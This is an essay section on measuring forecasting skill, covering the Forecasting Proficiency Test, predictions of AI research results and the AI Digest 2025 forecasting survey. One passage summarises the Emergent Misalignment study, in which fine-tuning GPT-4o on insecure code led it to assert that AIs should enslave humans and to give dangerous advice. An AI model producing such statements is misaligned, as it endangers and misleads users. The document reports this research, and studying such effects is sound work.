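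### Past accuracy against intelligence and effort

Before the 2018 season, the volunteers spent an average of 51 minutes on tests of numerical reasoning and pattern completion, questionnaires about their thinking style, and a quiz on current affairs. Intelligence correlated with forecasting accuracy at only about 0.2. In 2019, the two numerical tests still in use had slightly higher correlations, of 0.23 to 0.30. Even a correlation of 0.3 accounts for only 9% of the variation in accuracy.

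Once 20 questions had resolved, Himmelstein, Atanasov and Budescu could predict a forecaster's later accuracy better from past performance than from all of these tests together. On questions kept out of the analysis, predictions based on past performance had a correlation of 0.41 with accuracy among the volunteers, against 0.22 for predictions based on the psychological tests. Among the paid workers, the correlations were 0.55 and 0.21. Adding the test results to past performance did not improve the predictions.

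"Past performance" includes effort as well as accuracy. When fewer than 40 questions had resolved, the number of forecasts a volunteer had made predicted their future accuracy better than their past accuracy did. This seems to be largely because some volunteers kept returning to the same questions and updating their answers. After 40 questions, past accuracy became the better predictor. Among the paid workers, who all had to do similar amounts of work, past accuracy was the better predictor from the start.

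Frequent updating helps forecasters do well in tournaments, but it may not help much with judging the long-run future of AI. Someone who checks the news every week will do well on a question that closes in two months, but what she reads next month can't improve a probability she states today for an event in 2050.

Scores on the current-affairs quiz had a correlation of only about 0.1 with accuracy, but I would not conclude from this that knowing the subject hardly matters. The quiz's reliability was 0.44 in 2018 and zero in the shortened 2019 version, so it could hardly have predicted anything. The questions also covered so many countries and topics that few people can have known much about most of them. Knowledge may well matter more when all the questions are about one technical field.

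### The Forecasting Proficiency Test

In *Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction*, Atanasov and Himmelstein (2023) advise anyone with enough time and money to copy the Good Judgment Project by starting with thousands of people, asking them 100 or more questions, and keeping the top 2%. For everyone else, they review signs of skill roughly in order of how closely these correlate with accuracy. Accuracy itself comes first, followed by agreement with other forecasters' estimates, behaviour such as frequent updating, psychological tests, and finally signs of expertise, such as CVs and knowledge quizzes. They use "expertise" to mean the sort of thing a CV can show, as distinct from forecasting skill.

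The Forecasting Proficiency Test is an attempt to find such people in about an hour. Himmelstein, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *The Forecasting Proficiency Test*, combine short cognitive tasks with real forecasting questions. Merkle, Petrov and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying good forecasters via adaptive cognitive tests*, list thirteen cognitive tests that the project tried out. Some are conventional measures of intelligence, such as completing patterns or continuing a number series (after 2, 5, 11, 23 comes 47). Others are closer to what forecasters do:

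- In the Bayesian updating task, people revise a probability as evidence comes in. Suppose one bag holds 70% red chips and another 30%, and you don't know which bag you have. If you draw a red chip, the chance that you have the mostly red bag should rise from 50% to 70%.
- The denominator neglect task catches people who think that 9 chances in 100 are better than 1 in 10 because 9 is the bigger number.
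- A test of decision-making competence includes following a stated rule for choosing between options, for example "buy the cheapest phone that scores at least 4 for battery life".
- In the time series task, people extend a series of past values.

According to Himmelstein, Zhu and colleagues, Bayesian reasoning and sensitivity to base rates (how common something is to begin with) predict accuracy even after controlling for traditional measures of intelligence.

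The forecasting items ask for the future value of a regularly published figure. *Measuring Forecasting Proficiency*, by Setti, Feuerstahler and colleagues, gives the example of the 12-month change in US food prices as of May 2024. Testers can reuse items like this every month. People answer with quantiles, such as the values they think the result has a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of falling below.

The usual score for such answers, the S-score, assigns a penalty to each quantile. If someone gives a value q as her p-quantile and the result is x, the penalty is p(x − q) if the result is above q and (1 − p)(q − x) if it is below. Suppose she says there is a 90% chance that food inflation will be below 3%. If it turns out to be 5%, the penalty is 0.9 × 2 = 1.8. If it turns out to be 1%, the penalty is only 0.1 × 2 = 0.2. As with the Brier score, forecasters get the best expected score by answering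 honestly.

The pilot study had 170 participants, recruited on Facebook, who took the cognitive tests and answered 15 forecasting questions about economics, politics and entertainment. The main study had more than 1,000 participants and ran in several waves.

The test is quick to take. A tester can score the cognitive tasks immediately but usually has to wait a month or more for the published figures needed to score the forecasting items. The cognitive tasks alone explain about 40% of the variation in accuracy.

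### What the 75% refers to

The most striking claim about the test is that an hour of testing explains 75% of the variance in forecasters' accuracy "about a wide variety of events". That would correspond to a correlation of about 0.87, far above anything in the Hybrid Forecasting Competition. (Another account of the test puts the share at just over 60%, which is still very high.)

The abstract that makes the claim doesn't name the accuracy measure, but related work on the same project suggests what it was. Merkle and colleagues measured accuracy in the pilot by average S-score. Setti and colleagues report that the preregistered plan for the main study used forecasts from three intermediate waves to predict accuracy on forecasts from the first and seventh waves, which were about a month apart. So the 75% most likely refers to quantile forecasts of the kind just described, made within a few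 weeks of the test, and not to Brier scores on geopolitical events. The published descriptions of the items mention no questions about AI and no horizon beyond months.

The 75% is less surprising because part of the test consists of the same sort of forecast that the test predicts. That is good test design, for the same reason that choosing moves is a better test of chess players than recalling positions. But the 75% measures how well people's forecasts of next month's figures, supplemented by their results on the cognitive tasks, predict their other forecasts of next month's figures.

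The result also depends on who took the test. No test can explain more of the variance in a set of scores than those scores' own reliability, so the accuracy scores must have been very consistent, unless the 75% refers to an estimate with the noise already removed. Scores are consistent when people differ a lot, as these participants did. Setti and colleagues left some answers out of their charts because those answers were more than nine standard deviations from the outcome, based on how much the quantity being forecast had varied in the past. A one-hour test can easily identify people who give such answers.

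The test is better at detecting weak forecasters than at picking out the best. The top 20% of test-takers made forecasts about as accurate as those of previously identified superforecasters. But only two-thirds of those superforecasters scored above the 75th percentile, so using the test to select the top quarter would exclude a third of the superforecasters.

The 75% could shrink to about 25% among AI researchers and experienced forecasters, the people we most want to rank in debates about AI. Suppose the standard deviation of their scores is a third of the general sample's. The variance that the test explains then falls to a ninth, from 75 units to about 8. If the 25 units that it doesn't explain stay the same, the test explains about 8 units out of 33, or 25%.

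One way of scoring the test has a further problem. Setti and colleagues propose a statistical model in which better forecasters have less scattered errors. The model allows for outcomes that surprised everyone, so a person gets the highest ability estimate by matching the model's expected forecast for each item. This makes sense for food prices, where someone who alone predicts a sudden jump has probably been lucky. But if everyone else expects 2% and one person correctly says 5%, this improves her S-score but not her estimated ability. Such an estimate would be a poor way to find the person who is right about AI when most people are wrong.

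### Whether good judgment is general

Judging the long-run future of AI is very different from forecasting food prices, so it would help to know whether good forecasters are also good at other kinds of reasoning. Mellers and colleagues gave two online surveys to superforecasters, less accurate forecasters from the same tournaments, and undergraduates with no forecasting experience. The first survey included 173 superforecasters, 75 less accurate forecasters and 92 undergraduates, and the second included 67, 90 and 186, respectively.

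Superforecasters did best, by a wide margin, on five problems that call for Bayes' rule. In one of these, 1% of 40-year-old women who attend screening have breast cancer. A mammogram is positive for 80% of those who have it and for 9.6% of those who don't, and the question is how likely a woman with a positive result is to have cancer. The answer is

0.01 × 0.8 / (0.01 × 0.8 + 0.99 × 0.096) ≈ 7.8%.

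Forty percent of superforecasters got within a percentage point of this, compared with 18% of the other forecasters and 11% of the undergraduates. The gaps on the other four problems were similar. But superforecasters who got a problem wrong were generally about as far off as everyone else who got it wrong. Superforecasters seem to have been more likely to know the rule or to think of using it, but their intuitions seem to have been no better when they didn't.

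Superforecasters were also better than other forecasters and undergraduates at choosing the more informative of two medical tests (77% correct, against 63% and 54%), and they drew sharper distinctions between phrases such as "almost impossible" and "almost certain". When asked whether to order a test that couldn't change the treatment, 71% of superforecasters correctly declined, far more than the 38% of undergraduates but not significantly more than the 63% of other forecasters. In a puzzle about which two pieces of information to gather, 41% of superforecasters chose a useful pair, compared with 36% of other forecasters and 32% of undergraduates, but these differences could be due to chance. Superforecasters were no better than the other groups at keeping the meaning of a word like "likely" constant from one event to another.

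Superforecasters therefore won or tied on every task, which fits the idea that good judgment is partly a general skill. When Mellers and colleagues combined all the tasks into one score, its correlation with being a superforecaster was 0.46 in the first survey and 0.60 in the second. They estimate that perfectly reliable tasks would have raised these figures to 0.73 and 0.84. But the comparison group included the undergraduates, who were on average 17 years younger than the forecasters and had no degrees, so some of the correlation may reflect age and education. Within the surveys, people's scores on the different kinds of task were only weakly correlated (0.20 on average).

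### From next month to the long run

These tests are reliable if they have enough questions. They also identify people who forecast better than other participants and, in the tournaments, better than professional analysts. There is much less evidence that this skill carries over to long-run judgment about AI. The most relevant evidence comes from the generality study, but its problems have correct answers that a person can work out from the numbers given.

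The hard part of reasoning about AI is estimating the probabilities to put into Bayes' rule. Two people might both put the chance of transformative AI by 2040 at 20%, and both apply the rule correctly when a new model does unexpectedly well on a benchmark. One thinks this result is four times as likely if transformative AI is coming by 2040 as if it isn't, so she moves to 50%. The other thinks it is only 1.2 times as likely, and moves to 23%. They would get the same score on the mammogram problem, because none of these tests measures how people judge the strength of evidence from benchmarks.

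Questions about next month's figures may reward people for expecting little change, a habit that could make their longer-range forecasts less accurate. Food inflation in May is usually close to food inflation in April, so people who predict something near the latest value do well. The tournament questions were more varied, but they also closed within months, and the question writers preferred events with a 10% to 90% chance of happening.

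Himmelstein, Atanasov and Budescu call it an open question how well their results would apply to other domains, particularly ones where forecasters have more expertise, though they think past performance might be even more informative there. That seems plausible for AI questions that resolve in a few months, and researchers could check it fairly easily by giving the one-hour test to people who already make scored forecasts about AI.

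Until someone does, these tests too are probably more useful for ruling people out. A person who ignores base rates she is given is unlikely to do better when she has to estimate them.

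## Predicting what AI systems do and how AI experiments turn out

None of the published questions in the one-hour forecasting test are about AI, so an obvious improvement is to test people on AI itself. A tester can show people a problem and ask whether a particular AI system will solve it, or describe an experiment and ask how it turned out. Any number of people can answer the same question, and because the tester can know the answers in advance, people could take the test and get their scores within an hour.

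### Guessing what GPT-4 can do

*A GPT-4 Capability Forecasting Challenge* (Carlini, 2023) turned this idea into an online game. The player sees a question and states the probability, from 0 to 1, that OpenAI's language model GPT-4 answers it correctly. In the first question, GPT-4 has to name the capital of France. Nicholas Carlini, a computer scientist, had noticed that many people speak very confidently about what language models can and can't do, and suspected that most of them didn't know what current models could do.

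Scoring the answers would expose such people. Suppose GPT-4 gets 30 of 50 questions right. A sceptic who gives it a 20% chance on every question has a Brier score of 0.40, worse than the 0.25 she would get by always saying 50%. To do well, a player has to tell which questions are easy for GPT-4 and which are hard. The task tests the skill almost as directly as a game of chess tests skill at chess, because predicting which questions GPT-4 will get right is a large part of knowing what it can do.

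But this was a public game, not a controlled study. Players chose to take part, they came with whatever experience of GPT-4 they had, and there was no comparison group. A player can learn something about her own overconfidence from the game, but we can't use it to identify who is good at predicting AI systems.

The questions also became outdated quickly, unlike a chess position from the 1940s, which still tests chess skill because the rules haven't changed. Carlini's questions are about GPT-4 as it was at launch. He made the game in August 2023, which he calls "AGES ago in LLM time", and he warns that current models probably behave very differently. Someone who does well on it today may just remember how an old model behaved.

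A tester could learn more by writing new questions for each new model and collecting predictions before anyone has used it. People who predicted well across several models would seem to understand something about how AI systems improve. If their advantage disappeared with every release, they may only have learned patterns specific to particular models, like the student who learned to recall chess positions from patterns at the edge of the board.

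### Choosing the better research idea

Predicting research results is closer to judging the long-run future of AI, since anyone who expects a line of research to stall or advance quickly is predicting its results. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) built a test from conference papers. Each item describes two ideas with the same goal, such as two ways of jailbreaking a model (getting it to answer requests it should refuse), and names at least three benchmarks, which are standard tests for comparing AI methods. The task is to say which idea did better on more of the benchmarks.

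Both ideas come from the same paper, so differences between two teams' methods can't distort the comparison. Students checked the items against the original papers over four rounds and found errors in 2.5% of the labels in the last round.

For the human comparison, Wen and colleagues used 45 pairs of ideas from natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI that deals with text. They recruited 25 specialists, a group of five for each of five topics, such as reasoning or alignment. Each specialist judged about nine pairs and spent about nine minutes on each. The specialists had written an average of 18.6 papers, and 68% had published on their assigned topic.

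The groups' majority votes were right on 22 out of 45 pairs (48.9%), about what we would expect from tossing a coin. Wen and colleagues also built an AI system for the task, combining a search tool for older papers with a version of the language model GPT-4.1 that they had trained further on 6,000 other pairs. The system got 29 out of 45 right (64.4%).

Counting only the best specialist on each topic raises the humans' accuracy to 60%. But Wen and colleagues picked these specialists by their scores on the same pairs. If five people guessed at random on nine pairs each, the best of them would get about 69% right on average. The specialists' answers weren't fully independent, which would lower the 69% somewhat, but 60% is still no evidence that any of them had skill.

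With only 45 pairs, the true accuracy of the majority votes could be anywhere from about 35% to 63%, so the specialists may have had a modest ability that the test missed. It's less likely that the results were unpredictable, because the system was right on 77% of all 1,585 test pairs, which cover several areas of AI. The system was also scored more strictly than the humans, since it had to choose the same idea whichever one came first.

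The system may partly have learned what the winning ideas in published papers look like. Papers mostly report methods that worked, so these pairs are not a fair sample of the ideas researchers consider. On 33 pairs involving unpublished ideas, the system got 63.6% right. That's encouraging, but random guessing would do at least as well about 8% of the time.

If chess masters did no better than chance on a chess test, we would throw out the test, because tournament results show that masters are good at chess. We can't do the same with a test of AI researchers, because nobody keeps a rating of how well they pick ideas, and publications and citations are close to the kind of reputation that Ericsson and Smith wanted to stop relying on. Specialists may have little ability to tell in advance which ideas will work, or the test may leave out whatever they normally use to judge them.

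The second explanation has some merit, because researchers rarely have to choose between two written summaries in nine minutes. They can run a small pilot experiment, see what goes wrong and change the idea, and this may be the main thing good researchers do better than others.

However, this defence of the specialists barely applies to long-run judgment about AI, because nobody can run a pilot experiment to test a forecast about 2045. If researchers' skill depends on quick feedback, we should expect them to show little of it on questions without such feedback.

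The study included no novices, so it can't show whether specialists at least predict better than novices do. Novices might do worse than chance if complicated ideas impress them. Wen and colleagues report that mathematically complex but ineffective ideas often misled the specialists too. For now, a good publication record seems a weak reason to trust someone's hunch about which of two similar methods will work. The study provides less evidence about broader hunches, such as whether language models as a whole will stop improving.

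### Predicting how much an idea helps

Asking people how large an effect will be gives the tester more information per question than asking them to choose between two ideas, where the answer is either right or wrong. Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026) provide a template for such a test in *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?* They tested five AI models and no humans, but people could take the same test.

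The experiments tested changes to programs for eight small machine-learning competitions, such as detecting toxic comments or identifying dog breeds. Three AI models proposed the changes, wrote the code and ran it. The researchers asked for some changes that would help and some that would sound plausible but make the results worse. Claude Fable 5.1, for example, suggested averaging a program's predictions with those of a second model, which reduced the error from 0.432 to 0.361. After the researchers excluded failed runs and unusable answers, 269 changes remained.

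Each of the five models then received the existing program, its score and the proposed change, and predicted the new score. To put the competitions on one scale, Bansal and colleagues divided every change in score by the standard deviation of the score changes in that competition. Their main measure of accuracy is R², the share of the variation in results explained by a straight line relating them to the predictions. It ranges from 0, if the line explains none of the variation, to 1, if all the points lie on the line.

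The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, had an R² of 0.49 and predicted the right direction for 82% of the ideas. The worst, Kimi K3, had an R² of 0.13 but got the direction right for 69%. Scoring the models on direction alone would have made them look much more alike. Under a simple bell-curve model, picking the idea that a predictor ranks highest gives on average √R² of the gain from the best idea, which is about 70% for Opus 5.5 and 36% for Kimi K3.

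Bansal and colleagues also conclude that all the models underestimate large changes. When the real change was two standard deviations, for instance, Opus 5.5 predicted about 1.2. Even an ideal forecaster would underestimate the largest changes, because nobody with incomplete information can tell exactly which ideas will do unusually well.

A better check is whether the changes a model predicts turn out as large as predicted. We can work this out by dividing R² by the slope of the published line, which for Opus 5.5 gives 0.49/0.61, or about 0.8. The actual changes were about 80% as large as predicted, so the model's predictions were, if anything, slightly too extreme. A version of the test for humans should also check calibration in this direction.

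Accuracy varied widely between competitions. Opus 5.5 had an R² of 0.94 for toxic comments and 0.39 for dog breeds. GPT-6 Astra had an R² of 0.81 on a competition with tabular data but 0.02 on one about classifying leaves, where Opus 5.5 scored above 0.4. These tasks had the same format and the same short time limit, yet a tester who had seen GPT-6 Astra only on the tabular data would have badly overestimated its accuracy on the leaves.

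The models' ranking varied less across competitions than their accuracy did, at least at the extremes. Opus 5.5 beat Kimi K3 in all eight competitions. Some of the spread in accuracy is noise, because each competition had only about 34 usable ideas and the researchers ran each idea once. In a competition about requests for free pizza, a single idea improved the score by 2.75 standard deviations and accounted for roughly a fifth of the total squared variation in that competition. Opus 5.5 predicted this change almost exactly, while Kimi K3 predicted that the idea would worsen the score.

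We don't know whether people's skill would be as uneven as the models'. If so, success at predicting small experiments would be little evidence of skill at predicting the results of training a large new AI system, let alone its effects on society.

### Knowing which results are predictable

In *SciPredict*, Sehwag, Lau and colleagues (2026) found that specialists in physics, chemistry and biology knew when they could predict the results of experiments. Knowing this would make even someone who usually can't predict results useful. Sehwag, Lau and colleagues wrote 405 questions about the results of recently published experiments. Specialists answered questions in their own subfields and rated, from 1 to 5, how feasible it was to predict each result without running the experiment.

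The specialists answered only about 20% of the questions correctly overall. We can't compare this with the 48.9% in NLP, because many of the questions asked for a number or a written answer instead of a choice. The specialists' accuracy rose from about 5% on the questions they rated least feasible to about 80% on those they rated most feasible. Since their overall accuracy was only about 20%, they can have given the top rating to at most about a fifth of the questions.

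AI models were 14% to 26% accurate, and their accuracy hardly varied with how feasible they rated the questions. They were more accurate on the questions that the human specialists considered feasible, so the specialists' ratings reflected real differences between the questions.

If AI specialists have the same ability, they could help with long-run questions by identifying those that nobody can answer yet. But scientists probably learn what is predictable in their field by seeing which of many experiments turn out as they expected, and nobody has had that experience with transformative AI.

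### A surprising alignment result

Knowing who can predict results that surprise most researchers would be especially useful for judging the dangers of AI. In *Emergent Misalignment*, for example, Betley, Tan and colleagues took GPT-4o, a well-behaved language model, and trained it further on 6,000 examples of code with undisclosed security flaws. The new model also behaved badly in conversations that had nothing to do with code. For instance, it asserted that AIs should enslave humans and gave dangerous advice. On a selected set of questions, 20% of its answers were misaligned, compared with none from the original model.

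Owain Evans, a researcher on the team, told the podcast AXRP (2025) that they discovered this by accident while studying whether models can describe their own behaviour. He told the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours that he wasn't aware of any theory that predicted it. Before publishing, the team ran a small survey asking people to predict the result, without revealing that it was surprising, and the respondents didn't expect it. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, a follow-up by another research team, describes the respondents as experts and treats their failure to predict the result as a sign of an alarming gap in the field's understanding.

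One result and a small survey can't show who is better at predicting alignment experiments. But the survey avoided the easy mistake of telling people that the result was surprising, in which case they could have guessed that the obvious answer was wrong.

The experiment could also supply several questions. Betley and colleagues trained one model on secure code, and another on insecure code that the user had requested for a computer security class. Neither became misaligned in the main tests. Someone who believes that training on insecure code makes a model misaligned would have been wrong about the second model.

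Once a result is known, people can usually find a theory that seems to imply it. A written prediction made before the experiment is much better evidence, provided we also know how often the same person has been wrong. None of the works discussed here reports researchers correctly predicting a surprising alignment result in this way.

### What happens when people use AI

In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) at METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, asked specialists to predict the result of a trial with human users. In the trial, sixteen experienced programmers supplied 246 real tasks from software projects they knew well, and the researchers randomly chose whether to allow AI tools for each task.

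Given a detailed description of the trial, 34 economics specialists predicted that AI would reduce the time per task by 39% on average, and 54 machine-learning specialists predicted 38%. The tasks took 19% longer with AI. The programmers had expected AI to save them 24% of their time, and after the trial they still believed it had saved them 20%.

Specialists were clearly wrong on average, but each made only one forecast, so we can't learn much about any one of them from the trial. The person who predicted the smallest benefit may have understood programming very well or just had a low opinion of AI.

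The reward for accuracy was also modest. Most specialists could earn up to $50, and the payment fell with the square of their error. Under the published formula, someone who predicted a 38% saving would still have received about $20.

The programmers' forecasts were better than their average error suggests. The times they predicted for individual tasks correlated at about 0.6 with the actual times. AI also didn't slow them down on the third of the tasks where they expected it to help most. They had some idea of where AI would be more useful, although they were wrong about whether it would help overall.

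A test that scored only the ranking of tasks would therefore have rated these programmers highly. This matters for judging AI's long-run effects, because people who agree about which jobs AI will affect first can still disagree widely about how large the effects will be.

The answer may also have changed within a year. METR (2026) began a second experiment in August 2025 with newer tools. Tasks took an estimated 18% less time with AI for ten of the original programmers and 4% less for 47 new ones, but both estimates are uncertain enough that there may have been no effect. METR considers the data unreliable and thinks the estimates probably understate the time saved, because many programmers refused to take part if they had to do half their work without AI, or held back the tasks where they most wanted to use it.

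A specialist who expected AI to save a lot of time in early 2025 was wrong about the original trial but may only have been a year or so early. That error should count fully against her on questions about the next few months, but it's less clear how much it should count against her views about 2040.

Surveys are cheaper than trials, but forecasts of what they measure are hard to score. METR (2026) surveyed people about how much AI tools increase the value of their work. Respondents estimated a factor of 2 for March 2026 and forecast 2.5 for March 2027. If the only check in 2027 is another survey, the forecasts will be scored against people's estimates of their own productivity. The programmers in the 2025 trial were wrong even about whether AI tools had made them more or less productive.

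The METR trials at least include people using AI, unlike tests of models alone, but a programming task of an hour or two is a very small part of deployment. None of these tests covers whether companies would reorganise themselves around AI, or how governments would respond if many people lost their jobs. A person could predict every experiment correctly and still know very little about institutions. The results also arrive within hours or months, so nobody has to judge whether a trend will last for decades. In the earlier example of a conditional tree, these skills would help mainly with the first question, about programming problems, and much less with those about economic growth or catastrophe.

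### How to find out who is good at this

None of these studies is a full test of expert performance. Wen and colleagues tested specialists, but no novices or superforecasters, and each person answered only about nine questions. Bansal and colleagues used many more questions but had no human participants, and Becker and colleagues asked 88 specialists only one question. A proper study would need many specialists, each answering many questions.

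A test of these tasks would compare AI specialists, superforecasters and educated novices, giving each group the same background material and time. If superforecasters matched the specialists, general forecasting skill would seem to be enough for these tasks, whereas a better result from the specialists would suggest that knowledge of AI matters. The test would also need simple baselines, such as predicting that every change has no effect.

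The test should also compare participants with AI models. Participants could copy a model's predictions, so the tester would have to either ban AI tools or give everyone the same model's answer and see who can improve on it. Someone who can't improve on a freely available prediction may still be skilled, but we would have little reason to consult them.

The questions would have to be new, so that nobody could look up or remember the answers. Small machine-learning experiments work well for this. Each run in the 2026 study took at most 15 minutes, so a tester could produce hundreds of new results before each session. The tester could add questions about newly released models and alignment experiments, and a few about trials with human users, which are slower and more expensive.

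Each person would have to answer perhaps 100 questions. At nine minutes per pair of ideas, that would take 15 hours, so participants would need several sessions.

They would come back some months later for a second round, with new questions about newer AI systems. The people who did best in the first round would count as experts only if they kept most of their lead. It would then make sense to have them think aloud and study how they reach their answers.

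The second round could also show how far the best performers' skill extends. Some questions would closely resemble those of the first round, and others would be about a different branch of AI, much larger experiments, or the effects of AI tools on people's work. We would have little reason to trust the best performers about 2050 if they lost their lead as soon as the branch of AI changed. If they kept it even on questions about people's work, we would have a stronger reason to listen to them, though their scores would still cover only predictions about the next few months.

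## Scored forecasts of near-term AI progress

Forecasting next year's AI progress is closer to long-run judgment than guessing the result of one experiment is, because the forecaster has to decide whether a trend will continue. However, the tester has to wait for the answers. In 2019 the grant-maker Open Philanthropy commissioned 111 questions about AI progress from the forecasting site Metaculus, with deadlines from six months to more than six years away. By June 2023, 69 of them had resolved unambiguously (Prieto, 2023, *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*), so nobody could yet score the other 42. Later projects have mostly set shorter deadlines.

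### The AI Digest survey

Around the start of 2025, AI Digest, a website that explains AI developments, asked people to forecast the state of AI at the end of that year. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, analysed the answers with AI Digest and the AI Futures Project. The AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems automate AI research and then improve rapidly.

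AI Digest found most of the 421 respondents through its posts on X and its newsletter, so they were far from a representative sample of AI experts. About 73% reported some professional or academic experience in AI, and most of those had five years or less. Half expected human-level AI by 2030 and 90% expected it by 2040, with "human-level" defined as machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Three-quarters saw more than a 10% chance that human-level AI would have extremely bad outcomes, such as human extinction.

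Five questions were about the best score any AI system would reach, each on a different benchmark. RE-Bench consists of open-ended machine-learning problems, and a score of 1 matches a baseline set by human experts. The others cover software repair (SWE-bench Verified), hacking competitions (Cybench), everyday computer tasks (OSWorld) and very hard mathematics (FrontierMath).

| Benchmark | Best score when the survey opened | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Outcome |
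|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

These are good forecasts for a year in which most scores changed so much. Someone who predicted no change would have missed every outcome by a wide margin. Extending the recent trend would be a harder baseline to beat, but Epoch AI's analysis doesn't include that comparison. The analysis suggests that on Cybench, where the forecasts were furthest off, some people went wrong because they ignored the trend and reasoned that the problems looked hard, and others because they expected AI companies not to publish high hacking scores.

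The accuracy of the FrontierMath forecast was also partly luck. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced its o3 model, which raised the best score from 2% to about 24%. The median forecast made before the announcement was around 30% too low, and the median made after it was around 10% too high, so the errors partly offset each other in the combined figure.

Some of the outcomes are less reliable than they look. The RE-Bench result covers only five of the seven problems. OSWorld's maintainers changed most of its tasks in July 2025, halfway through the forecast period. Epoch AI first reported the final OSWorld score as 66.3% and later corrected it to 72.6%, which doubled the median forecaster's error.

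### Revenue, risk ratings and public concern

The rest of the survey covered AI's effects outside the laboratory. The median forecaster expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach a combined annualised revenue of $16 billion by the end of 2025, but they reached $30.4 billion.

Part of the error came from the survey itself, which gave a starting figure of $4.7 billion that relied on OpenAI's August 2024 revenue. Epoch AI puts the true figure for the end of 2024 at around $6.4 billion. Many respondents assumed revenue would double or triple in a year. Tripling $6.4 billion gives $19.2 billion, which is still far too low because actual revenue grew by a factor of about 4.8.

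Respondents overestimated how many Americans would name computers or technological advances as the country's most important problem. They expected 2%, and about 0.6% did.

The survey also included four questions about whether OpenAI would raise the risk ratings it gives its own models. The median forecasts were 60% for cybersecurity (from low to medium), 65% for model autonomy (low to medium) and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks (medium to high). All three ratings went up. The average Brier score of these medians is 0.26, about the same as forecasting 50% each time, though three questions about one company are weak evidence of forecasting skill. The fourth question, on persuasion, could not be scored because OpenAI dropped that category in April 2025. Several respondents based their answers partly on whether OpenAI would want to report a higher risk, so their forecasts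 reflected their views of the company as well as the technology.

The evidence that people forecast benchmarks better than effects comes mainly from the revenue forecasts. An error of 20 percentage points and an error of $14 billion aren't directly comparable, so a fairer comparison uses the respondents' own uncertainty. About a third of them gave ranges meant to have an 80% chance of containing the outcome. Between 70% and 87% of these ranges contained it on the benchmarks, compared with 73% on public concern and only 58% on revenue. By this measure, revenue surprised respondents more than any benchmark did, but public concern surprised them about as much as Cybench did.

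Epoch AI thinks forecasters did worse on AI's effects partly because they had less good data to extrapolate from. That seems right, and it weakens the case for using benchmark forecasts as a proxy task, since the long-run question is mostly about effects and there is even less data on the effects of transformative AI.

### Same forecasts, different timelines

People who expected human-level AI by 2030 and people who expected it later scored about equally well on the benchmark questions, so short-run accuracy gives little reason to trust one group's timelines over the other's. The average score was −0.014 for the early group and +0.059 for the later group, where higher is better and individual scores ran from around −6 to 2. If the groups were really equal, a gap at least this large would appear about 39% of the time.

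People with early timelines tended to forecast higher benchmark scores than the other group. Presumably this helped them on Cybench and OSWorld, where the median forecast was too low, and hurt them on SWE-bench Verified, where it was too high. If every benchmark had risen faster than expected that year, the early group would probably have been more accurate, and people might have taken that as support for its timelines.

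The comparison also covered a narrow range of opinion. Since 90% of respondents expected human-level AI by 2040, most of the group with later timelines expected it in the 2030s.

Even a survey with many such people might fail to distinguish them from the other respondents. Epoch AI's example is a disagreement between Eli Lifland, a co-author of *AI 2027*, and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize. Lifland's median date for AI of roughly human-level generality was around 2031, while Erdil has argued publicly for timelines of several decades. They have a crucial disagreement about how strongly benchmark progress indicates progress towards human-level AI.

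Suppose two forecasters both expect AI to score 90% on a programming benchmark next year. One thinks a system with that score is close to automating AI research. The other thinks real research involves large, messy projects with slow feedback, which the benchmark leaves out. Their forecasts will get identical scores, like those of the two forecasters in the conditional tree who disagreed only about catastrophe. Adding more benchmark questions won't separate them as long as they agree about benchmarks.

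AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* says that accurate benchmark forecasts would "naively indicate" that human-level AI is roughly on track for 2030. The qualifier "naively" matters because the inference holds only for someone who already agrees with Lifland about what benchmarks mean.

To separate these two views, a tester has to ask about a near-term outcome on which they disagree. Revenue could work, but one year of it isn't decisive, because $30 billion is tiny compared with the world economy and someone with long timelines can easily accept it. Several years would be more informative. If combined revenue kept growing by a factor of 4.75 a year, it would pass $15 trillion by the end of 2029. At a factor of 2.5, it would reach about $1.2 trillion. The first figure would be very hard to reconcile with the view that AI does well on benchmarks but has little effect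 elsewhere.

### A good median and a good forecaster

The accurate medians don't show that any individual respondent was skilled. Suppose 350 people forecast a benchmark score, with independent errors of typically 20 percentage points. Their median will usually be within two or three points of the truth, even if none of them is better than the others. Averaging removes independent errors but not shared ones, such as the assumption that revenue would at most triple.

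The evidence for individual skill would have to come from the leaderboard. According to the AI Futures Project, its staff member Jonas Vollmer came 10th out of 413 forecasters, and his colleagues Thomas Larsen and Daniel Kokotajlo came 16th and 41st. Kokotajlo was one of 138 people who answered before the o3 announcement, and he came 8th among them. This is the fairer comparison, because the others had seen major news that he hadn't.

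I think this counts slightly in favour of the group's judgment about the near future. But these are only the staff members who chose to share their names, and colleagues who discuss AI every day are likely to be right or wrong together. Lifland was in charge of settling the outcomes and choosing the scoring method, so he kept his own name off the leaderboard.

The main problem is that only ten questions resolved. With the single-question reliability assumed earlier for geopolitical forecasts, a ten-question test would have a reliability of about 0.34, so most of the differences between people's scores would be due to luck.

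Epoch AI notes that scores on the five benchmarks are also quite correlated, perhaps because they all reflect the same general ability in AI models. If the surprises on five questions have a pairwise correlation of 0.5, averaging over them removes only as much luck as averaging over about 1.7 independent questions.

This dependence can make a test look more reliable than it is. In a year of fast progress, someone who is optimistic about everything will do well at forecasting results on both Cybench and OSWorld. If a researcher split the questions into two halves, the same people would do well on both, but only because both halves reflect how fast AI progressed that year. The researcher might mistake this agreement for evidence of skill. To find out whether the optimist is skilled, we need to see her forecasts for other years, preferably including a slow one.

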